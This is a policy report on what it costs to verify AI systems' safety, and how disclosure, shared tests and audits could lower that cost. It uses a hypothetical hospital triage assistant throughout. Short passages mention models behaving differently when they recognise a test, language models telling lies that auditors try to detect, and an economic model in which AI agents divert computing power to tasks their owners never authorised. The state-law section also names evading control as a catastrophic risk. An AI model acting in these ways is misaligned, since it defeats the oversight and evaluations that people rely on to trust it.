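# Policy options for keeping the cost of verifying new AI systems' safety and robustness low

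## What checking an AI system involves and what it costs

Verifying an AI system means checking, without relying only on the developer's word, whether the system is as safe and robust as the developer claims or the law requires. The question comes up whenever an organisation buys such a system, a regulator allows one onto the market or an insurer covers the harm it might do. Verification is expensive. A system built on a large language model accepts open-ended text, can fail on inputs nobody thought to try and often changes several times a year. Much of the information that would explain its behaviour also stays inside the company that made it. Governments can affect the cost through disclosure rules, common tests, audit duties and legal protection for outside researchers, among other measures. Judging these measures requires a rough idea of what a check consists of, what its parts cost and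 who pays.

### Evaluation, verification, robustness and audit

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI triage assistant that reads an arriving patient's complaint and the nurse's notes, then suggests how urgently a doctor should see the patient. The vendor built it on another company's language model and updates it every few months. The vendor advertises that the assistant marks fewer than one in a hundred emergencies as non-urgent.

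An evaluation is a test or measurement of what a system can do or how it behaves. The hospital might run the assistant on 2,000 old cases whose outcomes it knows and count the missed emergencies. If the vendor runs the same test and reports the result, that is still an evaluation, but verification requires someone other than the vendor to run the test, repeat part of it or inspect the records behind it.

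A robust system keeps behaving acceptably across unusual inputs, repeated tries, attacks and changed conditions. A patient may describe a heart attack as heartburn, in a second language, with spelling mistakes. The same case entered twice should get the same urgency rating. Someone in the waiting room may learn which words move a patient up the queue, and the cases in a February flu wave differ from those in July. An assistant can keep the promised error rate on the 2,000 old cases and do much worse in all of these situations, so checking robustness takes more trials than checking average accuracy.

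An audit is a structured examination of a system or company against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. The auditor of the triage assistant would run evaluations, but also ask how the vendor decides an update is ready for release, read the log of past failures, and compare the release process and the log with a written standard.

Terms for checking AI systems vary in meaning, which affects prices because two quotations for an "audit" of the triage assistant may cover quite different amounts of work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" for confirming one specific claim and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or the organisation behind it; their audits include both. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" for work that also covers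 the company's procedures, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. The vendor did not build the language model underlying the assistant, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on such a model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too.

### Who needs to know, and what they can see

The hospital is better placed than any other outsider to check the assistant. It can try the assistant on its own cases, read the public documentation and include questions in the tender, but it cannot see the training data, the tests that the vendor ran and did not disclose, or what changed between the spring and summer versions. Once the assistant is in use, the hospital also sees its own near misses, though a single hospital will see few of the rarest kind.

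A regulator oversees the whole market, but without special powers it sees only published documents, complaints, and the incidents that companies must report by law. An insurer setting a premium wants a record of past losses, and new systems have almost none. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related harm altogether. The public has the least information, and a patient who waited four hours may never learn that software contributed to the delay.

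The vendor knows far more than any of them, but it has a release date to meet and a product to sell.

### The parts of the cost

*Required Evaluations* (2024), part of the AI accountability report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists five cost drivers, taken from a comment by the AI company Hugging Face: technical expertise, legal and standards expertise, expertise in deployment and social context, data creation and annotation, and computational resources. For the triage assistant, that means engineers who can build and run the tests, lawyers who know the medical and AI rules, triage nurses who know how frightened people describe their symptoms, physicians who label old cases with the right answer, and the cost of running the software thousands of times.

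The list covers a single check by one checker. It leaves out the costs of getting access to the system, protecting what the checker learns, delaying the release and repeating the work. For a product that is updated often, repeating the work can cost more than everything else combined.

Designing a good test is expensive because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports about $160,000 in API charges (fees for sending requests to a model over the internet) for one set of experiments on making tests more realistic. Pilots and discarded variants cost a further $32,000. Finding faults in an existing test is far cheaper. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of an automated check of a 500-task benchmark (a fixed set of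 test tasks) at $200 to $400.

Computing charges depend heavily on choices that have little to do with safety. Much current testing concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with the help of surrounding software, called a scaffold. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a 33-fold spread in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its index on Claude Fable 5.1, the model produced 13.1 million tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill) and scored 58 at the lowest effort setting, compared with 143.7 million tokens and a score of 66 at the highest. Testing costs also depend on the developer's own prices. A cut in one of Anthropic's prices had lowered the cost per task at the highest setting from about $5.16 to $3.76.

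Experts do most of their work before any model runs. RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, compares models with 71 attempts by human experts. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, has 8,316 separate grading criteria. A triage test would need emergency physicians, who would first have to agree on the right answer for each case.

Giving an evaluator access to a model also requires legal and security work. Companies resist opening their models to outsiders for fear of losing trade secrets or exposing personal data, so the parties negotiate who may see what, on whose machines and under which confidentiality terms. An evaluator that obtains access becomes a target for attackers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR, an AI safety research organisation, free use of a developer's models, and they used about $600,000 worth of credits over three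 weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR (2026) concluded that the thieves had reached no sensitive information, and it observed attackers probing its systems again in May. A small evaluator has to pay for defences against such attacks even in months when it has no contract.

Delay also costs money, though few people estimate how much. Brundage and colleagues expect even the lightest audit of a frontier developer to take from a few weeks to a few months, and the next level up to take months at least. If the triage vendor updates every three months, the longer audit may end after the version it examined has gone out of use. Waiting for the auditor keeps a bad update away from patients, but it also delays updates that fix known faults.

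Repeating checks multiplies these costs. If one adequate check costs *c*, and *k* parties each check *v* versions a year, the yearly bill is *k* × *v* × *c*. In a hypothetical case, ten hospitals that each spend $20,000 on checking each of the same four versions would spend $800,000 a year in total. Hugging Face describes this happening in practice. A developer pays for a set of tests, an academic group pays again for part of it, and then an audit organisation and a journalist each pay again, because almost none of the detailed results end up where the next team could use them. Multiple versions raise costs even within a single organisation. The research group EleutherAI released 2,464 intermediate versions of its Pythia models, and running a standard set of tests on all of them can cost more than the original training did.

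### Three different meanings of "cheaper"

A policy can lower the total cost of checking, move the cost from one party to another, or lower the cost of reaching a given level of justified confidence. People conflate these effects in public debate, but the triage example shows how they differ.

If one laboratory tests each version and all ten hospitals accept its result, the total cost falls from $800,000 to $80,000. If a law instead makes the vendor pay for ten separate checks of each version, the total stays at $800,000 because the same work is still done, but the hospitals pay none of it, at least until the vendor raises its price. Shifting the cost may still be worthwhile, since a small hospital that could never have paid for a check now gets one.

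Confidence needs slightly more arithmetic. Suppose experience with similar products puts the chance of a serious hidden fault in a new version at *p* = 20%, and suppose a check detects such a fault, when there is one, with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result the chance that a fault remains is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

A $20,000 check with *d* = 20% lowers the chance from 20% to about 17%. A $40,000 check with *d* = 80% lowers it to about 5%. The weak check costs roughly $6,000 for each percentage point of doubt it removes, and the strong one costs roughly $2,600. Halving the price of the weak check would save the hospitals money, but they would still pay more per point than with the strong check. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the last few points of doubt usually cost more to remove than the first few. It is therefore safer to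 set the level of confidence first and then ask for the cheapest way to reach it.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources: how far into the audited model the auditor could look, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. Combinations that gave equally good audits form a curve, which shows how much of one resource replaces how much of another.

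The most useful resource depended on what the auditor was looking for. Extra queries and computing helped more than extra access in estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to some other input. In detecting lies by four large language models, initial access to the internal layers gave most of the benefit, and more queries and computing helped modestly. A hospital worried about unequal treatment of two patient groups should therefore spend its money on more test cases, but one that suspects the vendor of doctoring answers would gain little from them without seeing inside the system. The first two results come from small classifiers that the researchers trained, and a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues do not estimate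 costs in dollars, but their curves show that the cheapest way to reach a given level of confidence can be more access, which costs the auditor little but may cost the developer a good deal.

### What the European estimates priced

The longest dispute over figures concerns the EU's AI Act, whose heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems. It began with the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS wrote with two consultancies. The Center for Data Innovation, a critic of the proposal, took a compliance cost of 17% from the study, apparently multiplied it by a high forecast of all European AI investment, and announced a cost of more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the main duties would apply to only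 about 10% of systems, a correction that alone removes about nine tenths of the total. It added that the 17% applied only to a company that met none of the requirements already.

Both assumptions were disputed. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), Voss, a member of the European Parliament, questioned the 10% because he thought the definition of high risk was too broad for the share to be that low. The other dispute concerned the quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls its own work. CEPS had estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Critics added a year's maintenance to the upper estimate to get about €400,000 for a small firm with one high-risk product, a sum that an EU official rejected, Tech Monitor reported. Commission staff left quality management systems out of the impact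 assessment because most AI companies already had them, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). The critics' figure is about right for the first year at a start-up with no such procedures, but an established maker of medical devices would avoid most of that cost.

The triage assistant is built on a general-purpose model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest version of the Act then under debate would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in such a model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, but it described its assumptions as very conservative.

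The next round was the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission put forward in November 2025 as two proposals, one amending the AI Act and the other the EU's rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The AI proposal became law in 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) claims savings of €297 million to €433 million a year from the AI proposal as it stood in November 2025. Very little of that saving comes from checking. The largest item, €222.75 million, comes from ending companies' duty to make their staff literate in AI, at an assumed €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies. Lighter documentation for mid-sized firms saves €2.5 million. Eunews (2025) attributed a saving of at least €225 million a year to simplifications such as lighter technical documentation, but that figure is almost exactly the sum of the literacy and documentation items.

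The part that involves verification is a saving of €68 million to €204 million from postponing the high-risk rules until technical standards exist. Commission staff took the 2021 baseline, €100 million to €500 million a year for compliance and about €100 million for verification, and assumed that both would be 34% higher without standards. About €34 million of the saving is therefore verification cost. The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary AI pledge. Of respondents, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% by 50 to 80%, and 27% by 20 to 50%; 40% could not say. With 80% for the top group and midpoints for the other two, the average is 34% only if the companies that could not say are counted as expecting no increase. Without those companies, it is about 57%.

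The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, called the package's savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and that criticism seems fair for the AI figures. Postponing a check avoids its cost this year, but also means it won't find any problems this year. Larger estimates, such as the one-off saving of up to €5 billion by 2029 in the European Commission's *Digital Package*, also cover data and cybersecurity rules.

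### What recent tests and investigations cost

Prices for actual tests are firmer because they reflect money already spent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) covers 21,730 agent runs, with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. That is an average of roughly $500 per model-benchmark pair, but on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, a single evaluation cost from $7.80 to $2,829. Hugging Face puts one agent's full pass through PaperBench at about $9,500, using an older OpenAI model. The Decoder reported that a full run of the Artificial Analysis index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, so the cost of running the same questions doubled with the model's price.

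These prices cover one run of a standard test. Running everything on the agent leaderboard eight times, enough to see how much results vary, would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Investigations cost more. In August 2026 METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the findings of an outside inquiry at OpenAI into an incident involving the company's agents. Two METR staff members and a contractor spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used roughly $400,000 in API credits, ten times the cost of the whole agent leaderboard. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR accepted no payment. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) contrasts the free credits with California's plan to certify independent verifiers.

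Only estimates exist for the cost of full audits of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues, who stress that their figures are very uncertain, suggest $300,000 to $600,000 for the lightest of their four levels, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the two highest. Nobody can yet carry out audits at those two highest levels. METR's credits fall within the range for the lightest level before salaries are counted, so that range may be too low for work that involves running models extensively.

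| Date | What the figure covers | Amount | Who pays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | New quality management system, one company | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | AI provider | CEPS |
| 2021 | Critics' estimate for all EU AI spending, to 2025 | More than €30 billion | European economy | Center for Data Innovation, quoted by CEPS |
| 2021 | All high-risk systems in the EU, with standards available | €100–500 million a year for compliance, about €100 million for verification | AI providers | European Commission |
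| 2023 | One general-purpose model under the strictest draft | 0.07–1.34% of investment | Model developer | The Future Society |
| November 2025 | Claimed savings from the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, as proposed | €297–433 million a year | Saved by companies, except €3.7 million by public authorities | European Commission |
| January 2026 | One audit of a frontier developer, lightest level (estimate) | $300,000–600,000 | Not settled | Brundage and colleagues |
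| 2026 | Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, one run each | About $40,000 | Research team | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
| April 2026 | One agent on PaperBench, one run | About $9,500 | Whoever runs the test | Hugging Face |
| 2026 | One model (Claude Fable 5) on the Artificial Analysis index | $9,940 | Testing company | The Decoder |
| August 2026 | Computing for one investigation at OpenAI | About $400,000 | OpenAI, in free credits | METR |

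Each row measures something slightly different. The European figures are forecasts of compliance costs, mostly for building and documenting a system properly, and a company might do much of that without any law. The benchmark figures cover computing charges but not the cost of the people who designed the tasks. They are also only the cost of producing a score, which is not enough to show that a product is safe to use in a particular hospital.

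The $400,000 figure excludes the investigators' pay and the time OpenAI staff spent collecting data and answering questions. It counts the credits at the price a customer would have paid, which is probably more than they cost OpenAI to provide. It also covers only a partial investigation. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledges a full one, including a search for the root cause in training, could take weeks or months.

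None of the sources in the table put a price on delay or reported how much confidence the money bought. Without a measure of that confidence, a reader cannot tell whether $9,500 for PaperBench is better value than $400,000 for an investigation.

Whether an audit is expensive also depends on what its cost is compared with. In comments to NTIA, the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while the Certification Working Group called audit costs modest relative to the cost of development. Both can be right, since a $300,000 audit would cost well under 1% of the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face gives for training a frontier model. For a hospital choosing a triage assistant, the same audit could cost more than the software.

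## Why too little checking is done when each party pays alone

If a thousand hospitals split the bill for a $300,000 audit, each would pay $300. The case for public action rests on how hard that is to arrange. Buyers cannot see how safe an AI system is before they buy it, and often cannot tell afterwards. Checking a system is expensive, but sharing the results costs very little. Whoever pays for a check bears the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, so buyers and vendors together pay for fewer checks than all of them would want. Every step of this argument has exceptions, some of them large.

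### What buyers cannot see

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the standard account of hidden quality, using second-hand cars as its example. Owners know whether their car is good, but buyers know only the average quality. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, so owners of good cars tend to keep them.

In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer. This is true at every price, so nobody buys a car.

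Sales of AI systems have not stopped, and a small change to the example shows why. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did, every car, good or bad, would sell at the same price. Quality would suffer instead. Akerlof observed that the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. A vendor that halves the number of emergencies its assistant misses slightly improves the reputation of AI triage in general, which also benefits its careless competitors. Better information can help. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated AI market in which participants chose better systems once they saw even partial quality labels.

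How much a buyer can learn alone depends on the kind of quality. Economists distinguish search qualities, which a buyer sees before purchase; experience qualities, which a buyer learns through use; and credence qualities, which a single buyer may never learn. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) adds "Potemkin attributes", which nobody can identify without information from inside the company.

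| Kind of quality | When the hospital learns it | Example from the triage assistant | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Before purchase | Price, languages offered | A demonstration |
| Experience | After some weeks of use | Speed, crashes | Ordinary use |
| Credence | Perhaps never | Rate of missed emergencies, bias against a patient group | Records pooled from many hospitals, or a costly test |
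| Potemkin | Never, from outside | How thoroughly the vendor tested an update | Access to the vendor's staff and records |

Most of what matters for safety falls in the last two rows, which need different remedies. An organised outsider can uncover a credence quality by collecting enough cases, but no number of cases shows what a vendor did before release. Cihon and colleagues place security in both groups. An attacker can discover a weakness from outside, but a customer that finds no weakness learns little about how the vendor guards against future ones.

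### A check is expensive to make and cheap to share

Suppose *N* buyers each value a check at *v*, and the check costs *C*. If *v* is below *C*, no buyer will pay for the check alone, even when *Nv* exceeds *C* and the check is therefore worth making. For example, if ten hospitals each value a $20,000 check at $8,000, none of them will order it, although it would be worth $80,000 to them together.

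Raising the value to $25,000 does not solve the problem. If the hospitals keep their results secret, each pays for its own copy of the same work, and if they share results freely, each would prefer another to pay. If all ten behave alike and decide without consulting one another, paying is as attractive as waiting when each hospital has about a 2.5% chance of ordering the check. That leaves a 78% chance that nobody orders it. Ten hospitals could agree to split the bill, but several thousand clinics, or a million members of the public, would find that much harder.

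A business can also run the check and sell the result. If the check costs $20,000 and ten hospitals pay $2,500 each for the result, the business makes $5,000. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives early examples of such businesses. John Moody issued bond ratings in 1909, and the forerunner of Consumer Reports reviewed milk, soap and stockings in 1936. Dranove and Jin consider systematic quality reporting attractive when other assurances fall short and the information's total value to consumers is large compared with the cost of collecting it. National markets meet that second condition more easily than local ones, because one report can serve millions of people.

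Companies that sell test reports lose sales when the results leak. A hospital that hears "version 4 misses heart attacks described in Spanish" no longer needs to buy the report. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model this problem for AI benchmarks with a fraction α, the share of a test's social value that its maker can collect. The maker stops improving the test when α times the extra value equals the extra cost, but society would gain from further improvement until the full extra value equals the cost. If α is a quarter, the maker will not spend $10,000 on an improvement worth $30,000 to users, because it would collect only $7,500. Esposito and Zhang do not measure α, so their result shows that makers invest too little but not by how much. They also show that, although results can be shared freely, test questions lose their value once developers can train on them.

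*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the argument to deployers, the companies that put AI agents to work. Each deployer chooses how much effort *e* to put into verification, at a cost κ(*e*) that rises more and more steeply. Their total effort, *E*, raises *s*, the share of agents' work that people can affordably check, because tools, precedents and safety lessons spread between companies. The harm from unchecked work is (1 − τ)(1 − *s*)*L*, where *L* is the amount of agent work and τ measures how well the agents follow human intentions.

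Each deployer bears only a fraction θ of that harm. It therefore stops adding effort when

κ′(*e*) = θ(1 − τ)*L* · ∂*s*/∂*E*.

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and the right side is the deployer's share of the harm that effort prevents. A planner who cared about everyone would set θ to 1 and choose more effort. In the simplest case, where the marginal cost grows in proportion to effort and each unit of effort prevents the same harm, a deployer that bears a quarter of the harm makes a quarter of the ideal effort, and one that bears none (θ = 0) makes no effort. Catalini and colleagues expect this to create a lemons market for agents' work, in which cheap, unchecked output crowds out careful work.

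The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that θ is below one, and the paper gives no estimate of θ. The fraction surely varies, since a vendor whose hospital customers can sue bears more of the harm than a company whose agents fill the internet with unreliable product reviews. The model also treats every deployer as tiny, whereas a firm that runs millions of agents would keep much of the benefit of its own checking tools.

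### Why rival developers gain from checks

Rival developers benefit from verification too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, starts from the ordinary commercial reasons for making a safe product. Customers who know the risks pay less for a dangerous product or avoid it. When customers cannot assess the risks, a developer earns less from making its product safe, but safety costs just as much. Accidents eventually reveal the risks, but they are a poor way to learn about irreversible harm.

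Competition can further weaken the incentive to test. When the first company to market earns the most, a developer that cuts its testing gains time, and its rivals cut theirs to keep up. They may all reach the market in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues treat this as a collective action problem, in which each company would take care if it expected the others to do the same.

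An invented example shows how verification can change a company's decision. Suppose a company earns 10 if it and its rival both test carefully, 2 if only it does, 8 if only its rival does and 5 if neither does. If the rival tests carefully with probability *p*, the company can expect to earn 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) by testing carefully and 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*) by cutting corners. Testing carefully earns more when *p* is above 60%. A company that cannot see into its rival's laboratory might put *p* at 50% and cut corners. Evidence that raised its estimate to 90% would lead it to test carefully. Askell and colleagues suggest several sources of such evidence, including outside visitors to the laboratory, explanations of release decisions and rewards for people who report faults.

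Evidence that a rival is trustworthy cannot help if the gain from cutting corners is too large. If the 8 were 12, cutting corners would have the higher payoff however trustworthy the rival was. A penalty would first have to change the payoffs, and verification could then show who should face it. Askell and colleagues think that established industries such as pharmaceuticals avoid this kind of race because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products costly. They also limit their analysis to markets with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and cite research suggesting that later entrants often do better.

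### Where reputation, liability and large buyers suffice

Reputation protects buyers well when they buy often, notice failures and can trace them to the product. An assistant that freezes on every night shift will lose its customers even without regulation. Dranove and Jin say that brand and experience are perhaps the most common assurances of quality but are rarely sufficient. A car owner may not know why the brakes wore out early, and a patient may not know whether the medical staff caused a bad outcome. If the triage assistant had a fault that harmed one patient in 20,000, a hospital with 40,000 arrivals a year would see about two cases annually, and its staff might blame the nurse for both. Warranties also give limited protection, since they usually cover only complete failure and are almost unknown in hospital care.

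Liability law gives vendors a reason to check their products by making them pay for harm. This works when the victim can identify the cause and the vendor can afford the damages. Suppose a company worth $1 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $10 million. It would refuse to pay $50 million for a check that removed the danger, even though that is half the expected harm the check would prevent. Askell and colleagues add that the victims may not be customers. For example, courts buy software that predicts reoffending, but its errors hurt defendants.

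Large buyers are the most practical exception. If a $20,000 check is worth $8,000 to each of a health system's 200 hospitals, it is worth $1.6 million to the health system, which therefore has good reason to order it. The health system may also have enough bargaining power to see the vendor's records, which helps with Potemkin attributes. Smaller customers benefit if the vendor then repairs the product for everybody or the health system publishes its findings, but not if the health system negotiates a version for itself alone or accepts a confidentiality clause. The exception therefore covers a good deal of what defence and public health care buy, but much less of what households and small firms buy.

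Specialists can do the same for small buyers. Akerlof noted that merchants who can recognise and guarantee good cars may profit from doing so, though he warned that such institutions can concentrate power. Catalini and colleagues predict something similar for AI, where the best checkers will work for a few firms rich enough to insure AI agents' work, while the open market offers only "best-effort automation".

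### Why good sellers do not always disclose

Good vendors have their own reason to prove their quality. Suppose four triage assistants are worth $100,000, $80,000, $60,000 and $40,000 to a hospital, and proof costs nothing. If every vendor stays silent, the hospital will pay the average, $70,000, so the best vendor publishes its evidence. The remaining three average $60,000, so the vendor of the $80,000 product publishes too, followed by the vendor of the $60,000 product. Only the worst vendor stays silent, and the hospital can infer its quality from the silence. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the theory behind it in 1981. If unraveling worked reliably, it would largely solve the lemons problem.

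When proof costs money, disclosure stops before every vendor has proved its quality. Suppose many vendors have products worth between zero and $100,000, evenly spread, and proof costs $20,000. A vendor whose product is worth *q* receives *q* − $20,000 if it proves its quality. If it stays silent along with every vendor below it, it receives the group's average, *q*/2. The two amounts are equal when *q* is $40,000, so the bottom 40% stay silent. If proof costs $10,000, only the bottom 20% do. Cheaper checks therefore lead more vendors to disclose their quality, even where no law requires it.

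Businesses may not disclose their quality even when proving it costs little. In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene inspection grades online. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of inspections between then and 2013 led to an online grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think some of the best restaurants withheld their grades to show confidence, which makes a missing grade hard for customers to interpret.

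Other theories give further reasons why firms may stay silent about quality. Hotz and a co-author showed that even a high-quality firm may withhold information it could disclose for free, because informed customers compare prices more closely and drive them down. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), buyers process disclosures imperfectly. As a result, firms disclose everything when uncertainty about quality is very high or very low, but some stay silent when it is in between. Voluntary certification can even do harm, according to Creane, Jeitschko and Sim, because it lowers the average quality of the sellers left uncertified, which can push some good ones out of the market.

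AI vendors can also disclose selectively, highlighting favourable benchmarks and under-reporting limitations, as Erlei and colleagues note. Buyers can penalise an omission only if they know what is missing. Unraveling, in which buyers' suspicion of silence pushes vendors to disclose, requires a measure that everyone understands and outsiders can verify. A hospital group could create those conditions for itself by rejecting any assistant without an independently confirmed rate of missed emergencies. A vendor cannot credibly prove how thorough its internal testing is until an outsider can examine it.

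Frontier developers have another reason to keep quiet. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses how a laboratory that publishes proof of a dangerous capability helps defenders prepare but also suggests to competitors that it has made progress, which may lead them to speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so in Ding's model they withhold warnings more often, the reverse of the pattern in which sellers with the best products disclose first. Ding still finds that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident, provided the laboratory's only reward for reporting is preventing that accident.

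### Whether AI also lowers the cost of checking

All these arguments take the cost of a check as given. Catalini and colleagues claim that the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it. In their model, the cost of automating a task equals its difficulty divided by computing power times available knowledge, so doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost of verifying the work equals an expert's wage times the delay before mistakes become visible, divided by the expert's experience. More computing power does not shorten that delay, which can range from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for an investment decision.

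Hiring more experienced experts may not make checking cheaper. If doubling an expert's experience halves the time a check takes but multiplies the wage by 2.3, the check costs 15% more. Catalini and colleagues also worry that the supply of experts will shrink, because people learn to recognise bad work by doing routine work when they are young, and companies are now giving that work to AI.

The gap grows partly because the paper's basic formula for verification leaves out computing power. When the model includes AI checkers, the price of checking also falls with computing power. The paper's objection is then that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it examines. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of faults together miss 4%. If both overlook the same faults, they miss 20%, the same as one check alone.

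AI makes checking cheaper where an answer is easy to confirm however the system reached it, as with mathematical proofs and the automated search for faults in benchmarks. For the triage assistant, AI could cheaply write thousands of variations on a patient's complaint. Physicians would still have to decide how urgent the difficult ones are, and some mistakes would surface only when a patient returned a week later.

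The total bill for checking can rise even when the price per check falls. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that this can happen with research papers, because a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible results, and even a better checker must examine each one. If the price of a check halves and the number of things to check rises tenfold, the bill rises fivefold. This applies most to the daily output of AI agents. New models and versions are far fewer, so cheaper tools could reduce the total cost of checking them. However, Esposito and Zhang expect good tests to become more expensive to write, because only questions near the limit of what models can do still distinguish the best models, and few people can write such questions.

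*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), by Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms whose AI agents may divert computing power to tasks the owners never authorised. In the model, market prices restrain the agents to some extent, but owners ignore how their own agents add to the risk of a loss that hits everyone. Welfare can rise if firms together move a little money from AI capacity into verification, but no firm has sufficient reason to do this alone. Adding verification on top of existing AI spending may not make people better off, because when all firms verify more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents' incentive to divert computing power partly returns.

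## Requiring developers to publish safety information in a common form

Developers already have much of the information that buyers pay to find out about an AI system. The vendor of the triage assistant has tested each version, logged its failures and, ideally, written down how it decides that an update is ready. A disclosure rule legally requires developers to publish such information or give it to a regulator. The developer writes it up once, so hospitals, insurers and officials no longer each pay to rediscover it.

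The saving depends on how long the information takes to read. In the earlier example, ten hospitals that each checked four versions spent $800,000 in total. Suppose instead that the vendor spends *d* on publishing its evidence for each version and each hospital spends *r* on reading it. For *k* hospitals and *v* versions, the total is

*v*(*d* + *kr*).

Using invented prices, if publishing costs $10,000 and reading costs each hospital $2,000, the total is $120,000. If the evidence is hard to follow and reading costs each hospital $8,000, the total is $360,000. Each additional reader adds to the cost of reading but not to the cost of publishing, so a clear common form matters most when many people need the information. The calculation assumes that the hospitals believe what they read. If they repeat all their own checks anyway, the bill rises from $800,000 to $920,000.

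### What each kind of disclosure saves

| What the vendor discloses | Example | What a hospital saves | What a regulator saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Share of emergencies missed, by version and language | Repeating standard tests, so it can concentrate on its own patients | Testing every product to find the weak ones |
| Methods | Which cases the vendor used, who labelled them, how many runs it made | Working out whether the result applies to its patients | Reconstructing a test before repeating it |
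| Safety plan | The error rate at which the vendor would withdraw an update | Part of the questioning in a tender | Discovering what the company promised before checking whether it kept the promise |
| Incidents | A heart attack rated non-urgent after the June update | Waiting for a rare fault to harm its own patients | Searching scattered complaints for a pattern |

Test results are of little use unless the developer also publishes its test methods. A hospital needs to know, for example, whether a low error rate was measured only on complaints typed in English, because such a rate is almost no evidence of how well the assistant will serve patients who speak Spanish. An auditor can compare a vendor's conduct with the written commitments in its safety plan, although the plan is not evidence that the assistant works.

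Incident reports are especially valuable for rare faults. If a fault causes only two cases a year in each hospital, staff may think the cases are unrelated. But if ten hospitals recorded the version number and the complaint in the same way, they would have about 20 cases a year to compare.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three US states have disclosure laws for the most advanced models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a very light-touch approach based on transparency. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).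 Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

All three laws apply to frontier developers, companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue including affiliates' exceeds $500 million, have heavier duties. The laws concentrate on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

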